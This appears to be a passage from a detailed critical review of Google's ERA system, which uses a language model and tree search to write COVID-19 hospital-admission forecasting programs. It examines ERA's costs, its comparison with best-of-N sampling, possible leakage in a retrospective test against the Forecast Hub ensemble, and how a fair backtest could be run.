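Aygün and colleagues adapted the rule from AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program. AlphaZero starts each search at the current board position and works down the tree, choosing a move at every level. It can do this because the rules of the game give a complete list of legal moves. There is no complete list of ways to rewrite a program, and the same prompt can produce a different rewrite every time. ERA therefore compares all the programs in the tree at once and can return to any of them for another rewrite.

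The two searches also get their values differently. A position in the middle of a game has no score yet, so traditional game search estimates its value by playing random games from there to the end, while ERA can run the program and score it directly. In game search, good results deep in the tree also raise the value of the moves that lead to them. ERA's published algorithm passes only the visit count back up, so excellent descendants don't raise a program's value, and the added visits make it less likely to be picked again.

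The remaining procedure is fairly simple, much like keeping a ranked list of programs and recording which earlier program each one came from. Its main advantage over some other simple searches is that it keeps every program. Beam search, for instance, discards all but a few candidates at each stage, so it can't go back to a discarded program when the current ones stop improving.

Referee 7 called the choice of tree search "undermotivated" in the *Peer Review File* (2026) and said the main argument for it seemed to be its success in AlphaGo and similar systems. The published paper justifies the choice mostly with test results. Google tried many alternatives on the Kaggle contests, including more elaborate arrangements of AI agents, and the simple version had the highest overall score. This tuning used Kaggle data, not COVID-19 admissions, so it gave ERA no advantage on the forecasts it was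 later judged on.

### What a search costs

For each COVID program, ERA sent the language model 9,607 tokens (fragments of words or code) on average and got 3,392 back. Running the program took 1.2 minutes on an ordinary processor. For a run of 2,000 programs, that comes to:

- 19.2 million tokens in
- 6.8 million tokens out
- 40 hours of processor time

This task took less time per program than the paper's other five. Programs that predicted zebrafish brain activity took 192 minutes each and needed a graphics processor.

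Google Retrospective needed a new model for each of 14 periods. Searching once per period would take 560 processor hours in total, with about 269 million input tokens and 95 million output tokens. The actual total was higher because the researchers repeated the search for each period and kept the run with the best validation score. A university group could still do this much computing. A team could run the search between one Wednesday deadline and the next, then run the finished program on the new data in about a minute.

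Scores usually level off after 300 to 1,000 programs, as in the land-use search. A higher score there means the predicted areas overlap more with the true ones.

| Program number | Score | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.632 | A combined measure of training error |
| 49 | 0.756 | A stronger pretrained image network |
| 102 | 0.793 | Longer training, with more protection against overfitting |
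| 549 | 0.811 | Another upgrade of the image network |

The best score in the tree of about 1,000 programs is 0.815, and the search got most of its improvement from the first hundred. The changes to the programs are ones that a competent machine learning engineer would try.

The COVID runs continued well past the point where scores usually plateau. Each extra program requires few resources but is another chance to fit the quirks of the six validation weeks. So an improvement in the validation score at program 1,800 is weaker evidence of better forecasting than the same improvement at program 50.

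### Search against independent attempts

ERA's search may be unnecessary, because a language model asked for the same program many times will produce some good ones by chance, and one could keep the best. Referee 5 made this point in the *Peer Review File* and asked for a comparison of the two methods using the same amount of computing, since there would be little reason to use a complicated search if the gap were small.

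The published paper makes such a comparison, known as best-of-N, for five language models. The task was forecasting influenza, so the scores below can't be compared with the averages of 26 and 29 from the COVID-19 season. They are validation scores, from the same dates that both methods used to choose their best program. Each score is the best of three runs, and lower is better.

| Language model | Best of N attempts (WIS) | ERA (WIS) | Reduction |
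|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 106.55 | 93.07 | 12.7% |
| Mistral Medium | 95.73 | 87.98 | 8.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.03 | 84.56 | 0.6% |
| GPT-5 | 78.04 | 74.55 | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.39 | 72.70 | 21.3% |

The paper's methods section gives N, the number of programs in the comparison, as 128, but the main text and the table's caption give it as 1,000.

ERA had the lower error with all five models, but the differences aren't equally convincing. Scores typically varied by about one point between runs, so the gap of 0.47 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is too small to count as a real difference. GPT-5's scores varied much more than the others, so its gap of 3.49 is hard to interpret. The gains for the two Gemini models and Mistral Medium are too large to dismiss as variation between runs.

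The choice of language model mattered as much as the search. Independent attempts by GPT-5 scored 78.04, far better than ERA did with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model used for the COVID forecasts. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked third of the five models when writing programs from scratch but first when it could build on earlier ones, which suggests that writing a forecasting program and improving one are somewhat different skills.

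Aygün and colleagues expect search to matter less on any given task as language models improve. They have one example from genetics, where GPT-5's independent attempts beat ERA at combining data from different experiments (0.674 against 0.667, higher is better). The influenza results don't yet fit that pattern, since the newest Gemini model gained the most from searching.

The comparison matches the number of programs but not the compute, because ERA's prompts include an earlier program and its results, which makes them longer. More importantly, ERA differs from independent sampling in two ways: the language model is given earlier work, and a selection rule determines which work it is given. The gains could come almost entirely from the first. Referee 7 suggested a way to find out, by asking what would have happened if ERA had always rewritten the newest program, or always the best one. Most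 people who write code with a language model do something like rewriting the newest program. Without these comparisons, the results support giving the model feedback but provide little evidence about whether the tree is a good way to do it.

ERA does more than best-of-N to improve its score on the validation dates, so some of its lead could disappear on new dates.

### What people did and what ERA did

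The search function in *ERA*, Google Research's public reference implementation, requires the user to supply two other functions. One produces a new program from an old one, usually by prompting a language model, and the other runs a program and scores it. For COVID-19, the scoring function has to contain the admissions data, the validation dates and the WIS.

Google Research's release includes a small worked example that predicts California house prices, and a referee who ran it found the code easy to use. But Referee 6 found that the release lacked the full prompts, the sandbox and the scoring code for each task. Those pieces largely make up these two functions, which contain most of the expert knowledge in an ERA experiment.

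People also decided how many programs to write and how many weeks to validate on, and they supplied the method descriptions for the three-date comparison. In at least one of the paper's other tasks, they also intervened between searches. ERA's first attempt at a general forecasting library for many kinds of data had an error of 0.82. The researchers then allowed it more preset configurations and advised it to use a library of public holidays, which reduced the error to 0.77. Another run of 500 programs reduced it to 0.734. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the search and how much from the researchers' changes.

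Referee 1 objected that the paper left scoring to the user without explaining how a scientist would design a score. The published supplement acknowledges that designing one for an open-ended problem takes expertise and creativity, and that users may have to revise it several times. Its example is a search for an exact formula for the gravitational radiation from cosmic strings, hypothetical objects left over from the early universe. The score measured how closely each proposed formula agreed with a precise numerical calculation at randomly chosen parameter values.

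A score alone may also not be enough for the search to find the underlying mechanism. When researchers used the system to model activity in a simulated zebrafish brain, an unconstrained search found models that predicted the activity through statistical shortcuts. The search recovered the mechanism that generated the activity only when the researchers supplied the brain's wiring diagram.

ERA started from a problem that epidemiologists had already put into a form that a computer could score. The Hub had fixed the target, the horizons and the 23 quantiles, and researchers had spent years discussing the WIS.

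Within those limits, the language model chose the type of model, the data transformations, the features and the method for producing quantiles. It also proposed the settings and rewrote code that didn't work well. The selection rule determined where to continue.

The final choice was also mechanical. A search returns the program with the best validation score, and for Google Retrospective the researchers used the same measure to choose among repeated searches. The series therefore had a rule for picking the model before the test weeks, which a fair win over the ensemble requires.

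## The season-long comparison and its result

Google Retrospective, the ERA series compared with the Hub ensemble over the season, combines forecasts from 14 models. Aygün and colleagues went back through the 2024-25 season two weeks at a time. At each step, ERA searched for a new model, which they tested on the next three reference dates. The comparison therefore evaluates a procedure that someone would have to repeat all season, rather than any single model.

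### The 14 periods

The supplement to *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* lists the dates. Each period has nine consecutive reference dates: six validation dates, then three test dates. The first period went like this:

1. ERA wrote 2,000 programs and scored each one on its forecasts for 5, 12, 19 and 26 October and 2 and 9 November 2024.
2. The researchers repeated the search. Each repeat produced its own best program, and they kept the one with the lowest WIS on the six validation dates.
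3. They scored that program's forecasts for 16, 23 and 30 November. The forecasts for 30 November cover the week ending that day and the next three, so they run to 21 December.

The second period starts two weeks later. Its validation dates run from 19 October to 23 November and include two of the dates on which the researchers had tested the first model. The same step repeats until the end of May.

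| Period | Validation dates | Test dates | Last week forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 October to 9 November | 16, 23, 30 November | 21 December |
| 2 | 19 October to 23 November | 30 November, 7, 14 December | 4 January |
| 6 | 14 December to 18 January | 25 January, 1, 8 February | 1 March |
| 10 | 8 February to 15 March | 22, 29 March, 5 April | 26 April |
| 11 | 22 February to 29 March | 5, 12, 19 April | 10 May |
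| 14 | 5 April to 10 May | 17, 24, 31 May | 21 June |

Period 11 has the same validation and test dates as the separate three-date comparison.

The repeat with the best validation score may not do best on the test dates. Suppose three repeats score 24, 22 and 25 on the validation dates, then 27, 30 and 26 on the test dates. The rule picks the second repeat because it has the lowest validation score, but that repeat does worst on the test dates. A forecaster working live would have made the same mistake, so a realistic test has to include it.

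The validation scores raise a problem because scoring a four-week forecast from 9 November requires admissions data up to 30 November, which nobody had when the forecasts for 16 November were due.

Two smaller points in the table of dates are unclear. The third test date of each period is also the first test date of the next, so the 14 periods cover 29 different dates, and 13 of those have forecasts from two models. It is unclear which forecast counted on those 13 dates. One figure caption gives the test as the "next two weeks" of unseen dates, which suggests, but doesn't confirm, that each new model took over as soon as it was available and the older model's third forecast didn't count. The table also gives the horizons as one to four weeks, while the main text gives them as the current week and the three after it. These are probably the same four weeks, counted from one instead of zero.

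### Why choose a new model every two weeks

For the season-long comparison, ERA wrote new code every time. In the first round of review, Referee 7 had asked whether ERA was supposed to write new code every few weeks or find one program that works everywhere (*Peer Review File*).

The argument for this is that different methods suit different phases of an epidemic, and with a six-week validation window, the search can favor whichever method has worked recently.

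The six-week validation window has an obvious weakness at turning points. Period 5 has validation dates from 30 November to 4 January and test dates from 11 to 25 January. If admissions rise all through December and then turn, the search will have selected a program that predicts continued growth just as growth stops. A longer window would make this less likely because it would include more than one phase, but the search would adapt more slowly. Six weeks is a compromise, and Aygün and colleagues don't report trying other lengths for this task.

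Only the code stays fixed within a period. Each program fits its parameters to the admissions history it is given, so the same code can produce an updated model when another week of data arrives.

To get this performance, a health department would have to rerun the search every two weeks, as the researchers did. Using only one of the 14 programs from November to May might give better or worse results than the series, and the season average doesn't show which.

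### What the models had to work with

Each model received the population of each jurisdiction and its past COVID-19 hospital admissions, starting on 8 August 2020. By the first test date, this history contained 223 weeks for each of the 52 jurisdictions, or about 11,600 weekly counts. This is a small dataset for machine learning, and the counts provide less independent information than their number suggests because admissions in neighboring states often rise and fall together. The data also covered only four past winters from which to estimate a typical January.

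The population figures let a program convert admission counts to rates and learn from all jurisdictions at once, even though a hundred admissions in a week is high for Vermont and very low for California.

The researchers did little to clean the data. They replaced missing values with zeros so that ERA could find programs that ran and produced a WIS, but this turns a week with no report into a week with no patients. If a state reports 120 admissions, then nothing, then 116, the program receives 120, 0 and 116. A model that carries the latest value forward will predict zero for the week after the gap, and a model that follows trends will follow a false drop and then a false rise.

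ERA could partly compensate, since a program that treated suspicious zeros as missing data would probably score better and be kept by the search. A zero in the outcomes would be harder to handle, because every sensible forecast for that week, including the ensemble's, would get a large penalty. Aygün and colleagues don't say how many values were missing, so it is hard to judge whether this affected the result.

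### Which rivals counted

The researchers compared Google Retrospective mainly with the Hub ensemble, but also with the individual teams. For the comparison by state, they used every Hub model that made state-level forecasts and covered at least 75% of the season and its horizons. The season had 29 forecast dates, so a team could miss seven and still qualify.

All comparisons exclude five models from one team because these models didn't forecast every horizon. Otherwise, a model that skipped the third week ahead would get a better average just by avoiding the hardest forecasts.

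The 75% rule allows a milder version of the same problem, because a team could still miss several weeks at the winter peak. Relative WIS would correct for this, but the paper reports plain averages. The ranking against individual teams is therefore less reliable than the comparison with the ensemble, if the ensemble's average covers the same dates as Google Retrospective's.

### 26 against 29

Google Retrospective had the best average WIS of the models compared over the season, at 26, and the Hub ensemble had 29. The difference is about 10%, but it could be anywhere from 7% to 14% because both scores are rounded to whole numbers.

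According to Google Research's *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI-powered empirical software*, the average WIS covers all locations and every weekly prediction of the season. If that means all 29 dates, each average summarizes 6,032 forecasts. The text doesn't give the Hub baseline's average for the season, so readers can't calculate relative WIS or tell from these two numbers how hard the season was to forecast.

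A 10% improvement is meaningful because few individual models have consistently beaten the ensemble. Still, few hospitals would plan differently because of a gain equivalent to three admissions in a typical state and week, although the difference could be much larger in a big state in January.

#### By state

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* reports that Google Retrospective had lower error than the ensemble in a majority of states. The paper plots the comparison but doesn't give the number of states in the text. If "states" includes Washington DC and Puerto Rico, a majority means at least 27 of the 52.

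ERA's search minimized the plain mean, which didn't require it to do well in most states. An average lead of three points across 52 jurisdictions adds up to 156 points for each date and horizon, and a handful of large states could supply most of that. Because ERA beat the ensemble in a majority of jurisdictions, it can't have won in those large states while losing nearly everywhere else. Its national lead could still come mostly from them, with differences close to zero in the rest.

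A map in the paper shows Google Retrospective's average error in each state, but not how that error compares with another model's. A table of relative WIS by state would show the comparison directly.

#### By week

The paper also plots the weekly scores of Google Retrospective, the ensemble and the leading teams, but its text gives specific scores only for a group of three April dates, when the ensemble did better, scoring 12.85 against Google Retrospective's 14.39. If the season averages cover all 29 dates equally, Google Retrospective must have averaged about 27 on the other dates and the ensemble about 31. So Google Retrospective's lead came from earlier in the season or from May.

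The season-long comparison also better addresses Referee 7's concern about low, nearly constant forecasts. Its test dates run from mid-November to late May, so they include the whole winter, when such forecasts would have large errors in any state with a substantial wave.

The plots that the researchers added for the referee are less decisive. One set shows forecasts for California, Washington DC, Florida, New York and Oklahoma, and the researchers conclude in its caption that the better scores don't come from a bias toward low, constant values. Another set follows Oklahoma, Puerto Rico, Texas and New York through the season. In the second round of review, Referee 7 described Google Retrospective's predictions in the revised manuscript's plots as "relatively flat", with a small dip in the middle. The referee thought ERA's models had their clearest advantage in their narrower bands, which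 still usually contained the outcome. The size of that advantage depends on how often they did, and the captions don't give that figure.

#### By repeated search

Two searches with the same prompt and dates can produce different programs, so a single good result might be luck. In the *Peer Review File*, Referee 3 asked for multiple runs with statistical analysis, and Referee 5 asked how often the researchers had repeated each experiment.

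The supplement plots every repeat's WIS by date, and according to its caption, "consistent trends" across the repeats demonstrate robustness. Such trends are limited evidence of robustness because errors follow the level of admissions, so the curves from two mediocre programs would also rise and fall together. The spread between repeats on the same date is more informative, but the caption doesn't quantify it.

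The separate influenza experiment gives a rough idea of how much the luck of the search affects the score. Repeated searches there typically differed by about one point of WIS, and such differences would partly cancel out over 14 periods, so luck is unlikely to explain a three-point lead. However, the influenza figure comes from validation dates, and repeated searches may differ more on new dates.

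### Could the lead be chance?

Aygün and colleagues report no confidence interval or significance test for the difference between 26 and 29. The result is less certain than a count of 6,032 forecasts would imply, because the forecasts overlap in time and their errors are correlated across states.

A very rough test would split the 32 weeks of admissions covered by the 29 dates into eight four-week blocks, treat the blocks as independent, and calculate the ensemble's average WIS minus Google Retrospective's in each. The standard error of the average gap would be the standard deviation of the eight gaps divided by √8. An average gap of 3 would be at least twice its standard error only if that standard deviation were no more than about 4.2.

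If Google Retrospective led by between 0 and 7 points in most blocks, the result would be fairly convincing. If it led by 20 points in one block around the winter peak and roughly tied in the others, the average would be about the same, but the evidence would come from only one good month. Anyone with the weekly scores could check which happened in a few minutes. Even a clear result would cover only one season, and seasons differ more than the blocks within a season do.

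### Data from 1 May, test dates to 31 May

The dates in the paper are inconsistent. Aygün and colleagues state that they used the data available on 1 May 2025 for the entire season. That was a Thursday, so the newest figure available was the preliminary one for the week ending 26 April. Period 10 is the last period whose test forecasts all fall within those data. The full schedule has 116 combinations of test date and horizon, but the 1 May data include outcomes for at most 90 of them, and for none from the five test dates in May.

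The last three searches have the same problem, since the validation forecasts for period 14 run to 31 May.

The researchers must have had later data for at least some of the work, because the three-date comparison includes all four horizons for 19 April, the last of which is the week ending 10 May. The simplest explanation is that they scored the late forecasts with a newer download and that the sentence about 1 May describes only the older one. Alternatively, the averages of 26 and 29 may cover a shorter season than the table of dates implies.

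If the two averages stop at 5 April, including the eight remaining dates would narrow ERA's lead somewhat, because the ensemble was ahead in April. If the April scores are typical of those eight dates, Google Retrospective would average 22.8 over all 29 dates and the ensemble 24.5. ERA's lead would then be about 7% instead of 10%.

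## Whether the retrospective test was fair

The teams in the Forecast Hub had to predict the 2024-25 season before it happened. ERA's forecasts for the same weeks came afterwards, which could have helped it in four ways. Its data included later corrections, and some of the test outcomes seem to have influenced which models ERA selected. Its language model may have read about the season, and the researchers knew how the season had gone.

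These advantages could account for ERA's lead over the ensemble even if they were small. If together they lowered ERA's error by 10%, its average WIS without them would have been 26 / 0.9, or about 29, the same as the ensemble's.

### Corrected hospital counts

Aygün and colleagues gave every model the admissions data as they stood on 1 May 2025, even for forecasts dated the previous November. They acknowledge that this ignores any differences from the data available at the time, but don't estimate how much the later data helped.

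Hospital counts change because some reports arrive late and others contain mistakes. Wednesday's preliminary figure, which live teams use, tends to be too low because hospitals have had only four days to report. Corrections can continue after the official figure comes out. Revisions usually raise the count, and most happen within two months, according to *National Healthcare Safety Network Respiratory Hospitalizations*, the documentation for a data archive kept by Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University.

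An undercount in the latest week can look like a change in trend. Suppose a state's last three weekly totals are 125, 122 and 120, but the preliminary figure for the last week is 105. A live model that extends the latest weekly change would forecast 88 for the next week, because the preliminary data show a drop of 17. The same model would forecast 118 from the corrected data, where the drop is 2.

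Delphi measured how much the COVID-19 counts changed between 23 November 2024 and 10 May 2025. Of 1,336 weekly counts for individual jurisdictions, 211 (16%) never changed. Of the 1,125 that changed, 510 (45%) had a difference of at least 10% between their highest and lowest published versions. Puerto Rico had the largest average difference, at 35%, followed by Arizona, Washington DC and Missouri, all at 25% or more.

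Some of these differences came from faulty releases that CDC later corrected. In Arizona and Minnesota, the whole recent history was wrong for a time. A team forecasting in real time had to notice such an error before the deadline or use the faulty data, but the error affected ERA's models only if it was still in the data on 1 May.

Revisions probably affected the national average less than these figures suggest, because states with many admissions have the most influence on the plain mean. Texas revised its counts far more often than other states, but its median revision was only 0.08%. The archive's documentation also gives a much lower overall estimate, with a median difference of 2% and a mean of 5.4%. The estimates may differ because Delphi's analysis of the season starts from the incomplete Wednesday figures, while the lower estimate may not.

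The best evidence on how data revisions affect scores comes from an experiment in Delphi's review of the season. The group ran the same model twice, once on the data available at each forecast date and once on the latest data. Using the latest data improved the influenza score by about 20% but made no significant difference for COVID-19.

The COVID-19 result suggests that ERA gained little from corrected data, but Delphi's model was partly protected from errors in the latest count because it also used emergency department visits. In most states, those visits tracked the final admissions count better than the first published count did. ERA's programs had only the admissions history and population figures, so such errors could have hurt them more. An effect half as large as the one for influenza would be enough to erase ERA's lead over the season.

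A live team couldn't simply have corrected the data on its own. During the season, Delphi's forecasters substituted their own estimates for eight COVID-19 counts that looked wrong, but only four of those estimates were closer to the final value than the published count.

The reporting rules also changed just before the first test period. Hospitals reported voluntarily from May to October 2024, and CDC's reporting protocol required weekly reports from 1 November. ERA's first search used validation dates before and after that change, and 10 of its 24 combinations of date and horizon were for weeks entirely in the voluntary period. A rise in early November could therefore partly reflect more complete reporting. The live teams had the same problem, so it gave ERA no clear advantage.

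### Outcomes that helped choose the model

In the first period, the forecasts for the last validation date, 9 November 2024, run to the week ending 30 November, but testing starts with the forecasts for 16 November. Some outcomes were therefore used in both validation and testing.

This table shows the week that each test forecast predicts. An asterisk marks weeks whose outcomes had already contributed to the validation score.

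| Test date | Horizon 0 | Horizon 1 | Horizon 2 | Horizon 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November | 16 November* | 23 November* | 30 November* | 7 December |
| 23 November | 23 November* | 30 November* | 7 December | 14 December |
| 30 November | 30 November* | 7 December | 14 December | 21 December |

Six of the 12 combinations have an asterisk. With 52 jurisdictions, that is 312 of the period's 624 test scores.

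The overlap is inferred from the dates in the supplement to *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, which lists the same four horizons for every period. According to the main text, each model was selected with "data from the preceding six weeks". If ERA followed that literally, it must have left out the validation forecasts whose outcomes were still in the future, and there would be no overlap. The supplement doesn't mention leaving any out.

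The programs could benefit from the test outcomes without receiving them. Suppose two programs had done equally well until admissions unexpectedly fell in the second half of November. The program that predicted declines more often would get the better validation score, so ERA would choose it. It would then have an advantage on the test forecasts for the same weeks. ERA chose from 2,000 programs per search and repeated the searches, so it had many chances to find a program that happened to suit those weeks.

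A forecaster working on 13 November, the deadline for the first test date, would have had admissions data only up to 9 November, enough to score 18 of the 24 validation combinations. Scoring the other six requires later outcomes, and five of them are forecasts for horizons 2 or 3. Errors are usually larger at those horizons, so the six probably account for more than a quarter of the validation score.

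All 14 periods have the same spacing. The overlap covers between 39% and 61% of the season-long test, depending on which model's forecast counted on the dates that two periods share. If the new model took over immediately, 71 of the season's 116 combinations of date and horizon overlap with its validation outcomes. If the older model's forecast counted, the number is 45.

There is no published estimate of how much this improved ERA's score. Someone with the individual forecasts could make a rough estimate by comparing ERA's lead over the ensemble on overlapping and non-overlapping outcomes. The comparison should stay within one horizon, because most of the overlapping forecasts are short-range and therefore easier. At horizon 1, for example, the first two test dates of each period overlap but the third doesn't.

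The three-date comparison in April has the same problem because its validation outcomes run to 19 April, two weeks after the first test date. Google Retrospective still did worse than the ensemble on those dates, so the overlap did not guarantee a win.

### What the language model may have read

A language model's output can reflect events in its training data, even if researchers leave those events out of the prompt. ERA used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google released in 2025, so the model's training data could include part of the 2024-25 season. Aygün and colleagues don't give the training cutoff date or test whether data from that season influenced the results.

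Gemini writes programs instead of making the forecasts itself, which limits the problem. Any memory of the season would have to influence the code.

The most obvious way for Gemini to use knowledge of the test period would be to write actual admissions figures into the program. Gemini seems unlikely to have memorized weekly counts for 52 jurisdictions, and a reader could spot them in the code. The researchers have published their best programs, along with the full search tree from one representative run for each task, so outsiders can check them for suspicious dates and constants.

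A vague memory would be harder to detect. If Gemini had been trained on reports that the winter wave was mild, it might write programs that predict lower admissions. The same code could come from ordinary statistical caution, because forecasters often shrink uncertain estimates.

Knowing that the winter would be mild would have helped in November. Delphi found that many states had a very small COVID-19 wave and some had none. Models that relied entirely on past seasons had about 4.6 times the error of the best model. But the small wave would soon have been clear from recent admissions data, and programs that kept predicting a large one would have scored poorly on ERA's validation dates. So foresight from training data is probably a smaller problem than the overlap in outcomes.

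One test would be to repeat the experiment with a language model whose training data ended before October 2024. A weaker result wouldn't prove that information about later admissions had helped Gemini, because an older model might also be worse at programming. Another test would compare ERA's lead before and after Gemini's training cutoff. For instance, if the training data ended in January 2025, it couldn't have included admissions from March. A lead that disappeared after the cutoff would be suspicious, although a few weeks of poor forecasts could have other causes.

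Newer language models make it harder to rule out that the training data covered the period being forecast. In the separate influenza experiment, ERA scored much better with Gemini 3.1 Pro than with Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the newer model's training data included the influenza season being forecast, that could explain some of its advantage.

Web search creates a similar risk regardless of the training cutoff. For the three-date comparison, the researchers took some of their ideas from Gemini Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. A web search made after April could return information about how the season had developed or which methods had worked. The prompts used to produce Google Retrospective contained no ideas from Deep Research.

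### Researchers who knew how the season went

Researchers can design a test around what they know about the season, even with the right data and a language model with no information about that season. They might choose a method because it suits an unusual winter, or stop changing the setup once the results look good.

CMU's forecasts show how much a model can improve with hindsight. In the season's shared evaluation, its live submission, CMU-TimeSeries, had an average WIS of 44.8, compared with 35.2 for the Hub ensemble. But when Delphi scored its other models over the whole season, one of them beat the ensemble on every measure. These average scores can't be compared directly with ERA's 26. Aygün and colleagues give 29 for the same ensemble, so the two evaluations must differ in their forecasts or outcome data.

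The winning model trained on the weeks around the same time of year in earlier seasons and used emergency department visits. According to Shemetov and Weber's *Forecasting Season 2024/25 Summary* (2025), the CMU team first added this model to the live COVID-19 forecast on 29 January. The team had started in November with a simple average of two models based on past seasons and one that extended the recent trend. The two based on past seasons predicted far too many admissions in states that had no winter wave.

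The winning model didn't get its advantage from corrected data, since a version with the latest data scored about the same. The CMU team would have done much better by using this model from November, but they didn't yet know that, even though they had tested a range of models on the 2023-24 season beforehand.

ERA is less exposed to this problem because a fixed rule chose each new model. But people designed the rule after most of the season was over. They set the six-week validation window, the two-week interval between searches and the number of programs per search. If they tried other values and kept the ones that did best on the 2024-25 test dates, the reported score overstates ERA's accuracy. The paper doesn't report any such comparisons for COVID-19.

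#### An earlier win over the ensemble

An earlier model, ARGO, also beat a Hub ensemble in retrospect. *COVID-19 Hospitalizations Forecasts Using Internet Search Data* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2022) compared it with the ensemble from the older, university-run hub on admissions from January to December 2021. ARGO is a regression model that combines past admissions with case counts, vaccination rates and the popularity of Google searches such as "loss of taste".

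These are average absolute errors, in admissions per week. They measure single-number forecasts, so unlike the WIS they don't take account of uncertainty.

| Model | National, 1 week ahead | National, 2 weeks ahead | States, 1 week ahead | States, 2 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGO | 2,897 | 9,436 | 115 | 244 |
| Simple autoregression | 4,726 | 10,957 | 134 | 276 |
| Hub ensemble | 6,302 | 10,856 | 162 | 265 |
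| Hub baseline | 7,168 | 13,183 | 193 | 320 |

ARGO had the lowest error in every column, but the simple autoregression's result is more revealing. That model used only the previous seven days of admissions and still beat the ensemble by 25% nationally at one week ahead. It would be surprising if such a basic model were really that much better than the Hub teams' combined forecasts.

Some of the lead over the CDC ensemble may have come from making the forecasts retrospectively. Wang and colleagues describe their data by date range, not by the version available on each forecast day, so both of their models may have had more accurate recent counts than the teams forecasting in real time. That would help most at short horizons, which is consistent with the autoregression doing no better than the ensemble at two weeks ahead.

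The comparison between ARGO and the autoregression is more reliable, because Wang and colleagues ran both models themselves over the same period. ARGO's lower error suggests that its additional data helped. They also avoided one form of hindsight by choosing the search terms using data from 2020, before the test year began.

A similar control would make ERA's season-long test easier to interpret. The researchers could run a simple autoregressive model on the 1 May data and compare it with both Google Retrospective and the live ensemble. If the simple model also beat the ensemble, much of ERA's lead could come from the test conditions. The same concern applies to the three-date comparison, where ERA's versions of Hub models beat the original live submissions in six of eight cases but were not themselves live forecasts.

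### What the live teams had that ERA lacked

The test also put ERA at some disadvantage, because live teams could use wastewater measurements, emergency department visits and their own judgment, while ERA's models could not. Shemetov and Weber report that emergency department visits improved their model more than Google symptom searches or wastewater data did. Several Hub models used such data, so some of that information could reach the ensemble.

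ERA's result is more impressive in that it did well with less information than the live teams had. But having less data doesn't make up for the test's other problems. Someone choosing a forecasting system wants to know how each one performs with the data it would have in actual use. The live teams' additional data were available at the time, while corrected counts and future outcomes were not.

### How to run a clean backtest

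A backtest tests a forecasting method on past data. A fair backtest of ERA would recreate what a team could have known and done at each deadline. The following procedure would deal with most of the problems above.

1. **Fix the design on an earlier season.** Researchers could use 2023-24 to choose the validation window, the number of programs and the rule for selecting a winner. They should then publish these choices, along with the test dates and the score, and run the 2024-25 test once. If they change the design after seeing the result, they need another season to test it on.

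2. **Use a language model from before the season.** Its training data should end before the first test date, and it should have no web access during the search. If no suitable model is good enough at programming, the researchers should report results before and after the cutoff separately.

3. **Rebuild the data for each deadline.** For the 16 November reference date, the programs should get only what CDC had published by the evening of Wednesday 13 November, including any errors. Delphi's archive stores old versions of the counts, but it has the complete set of current series only from the week of 15 December 2024. A test that starts in November may need other saved copies.

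4. **Select models only on outcomes already published.** With data up to 9 November, the latest date on which all four horizons can be scored is 19 October. ERA could use the six dates ending then, or it could keep the original dates and score only the 18 combinations with known outcomes. Keeping the original dates makes the validation more recent but gives short-range forecasts more influence. A search that takes 40 processor hours may also have to start before Wednesday's figures arrive, in which case it should use only the data available when it starts.

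5. **Save the forecasts before scoring them.** Each program should produce all 23 quantiles for every place and horizon, and the researchers should keep the files unchanged. They also need to decide in advance which model counts when two periods share a date, and what to do if a program crashes. A live team that misses the deadline can't go back and submit a better forecast.

6. **Score everyone on the same later data.** The outcomes should come from one version published at least two months after the last forecast week, when most revisions are over. The ensemble, ERA and a simple control model should all have forecasts for the same dates, places and horizons. The control should run under the same conditions as ERA.

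7. **Measure the effect of corrected data.** The researchers can run the selected programs again on the final version of the data and report the difference in score. For the existing Google Retrospective models, they could do the reverse and replace the 1 May data with the versions available at each deadline. Since a program runs in about a minute, this would take roughly an hour for the whole season. It would show how much the corrected counts helped the finished programs, but it wouldn't undo their influence on which programs ERA selected.

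Even this procedure can't completely remove hindsight, because the people designing the test know which season they are testing and roughly what happened in it. Submitting forecasts to the Hub before the outcomes occur does remove it. Google now does this too. Delphi's list of live COVID-19 forecasters includes an entry called Google_SAI-Ensemble.

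## The fourteen strategies that beat the ensemble

Separately from the season-long series, Aygün and colleagues used ERA to test many modeling ideas, each in its own search. They compared the resulting models on three reference dates, 5, 12 and 19 April 2025, which gives 624 forecasts per model. Fourteen of the models had a lower average WIS than the Hub ensemble. Google Retrospective also consists of 14 models, but that is a coincidence.

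Every search used the same six validation dates, from 22 February to 29 March. This comparison includes only one Google Retrospective model, the one ERA selected using those dates with no method description in the prompt.

| Forecast | Average WIS, three April dates | Compared with the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Best ERA model | 11.63 | 9% lower |
| Hub ensemble | 12.85 | |
| Google Retrospective | 14.39 | 12% higher |

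The scores are low because April was quiet. The Hub baseline's score must be above 14.39, since the researchers' chart includes Google Retrospective and leaves out every model that did worse than the baseline. Relative WIS was therefore below 0.81 for the best ERA model and below 0.9 for the ensemble.

### Copying eight Hub models from their descriptions

The researchers started with eight models that teams had submitted to the Hub. They pasted each team's public description of its model into the prompt after the words "Use a" or "Use an", and ERA had to work out any details the description left out.

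Six of the eight replications had lower error than the teams' own submissions. The replications of JHU_CSSE-CSSE_Ensemble and OHT_JHU-nbxd did worse, and Aygün and colleagues point out that the originals used outside data that ERA didn't have. This is a little odd, because the researchers had chosen only methods that could work from the admissions history alone, yet the description of OHT_JHU-nbxd mentions additional predictor variables.

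Only one replication, that of CMU-TimeSeries, also beat the ensemble. The model's description specifies a separate regression for each of the 23 quantiles, fitted to all jurisdictions together on the latest 21 days of data, which is three values per jurisdiction with weekly counts. But the CMU team had added a quite different model to its live entry in January, so by April the replication probably had little in common with the live entry.

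The short descriptions of the teams' methods left most choices open, and ERA could make those choices by testing options on the weeks just before the test period. Comparing ERA's versions with the originals is therefore partly a comparison between different models. The result is good evidence that ERA can build a working forecaster from a few sentences, and weaker evidence that it improved on the teams' methods.

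### Combining them in pairs

Eight models make 28 pairs. For each pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the two programs ERA had written and explained how their methods differed. The researchers added this explanation to the prompt for a new search, with instructions to create something "TRULY WONDERFUL" and to combine the best parts of both programs.

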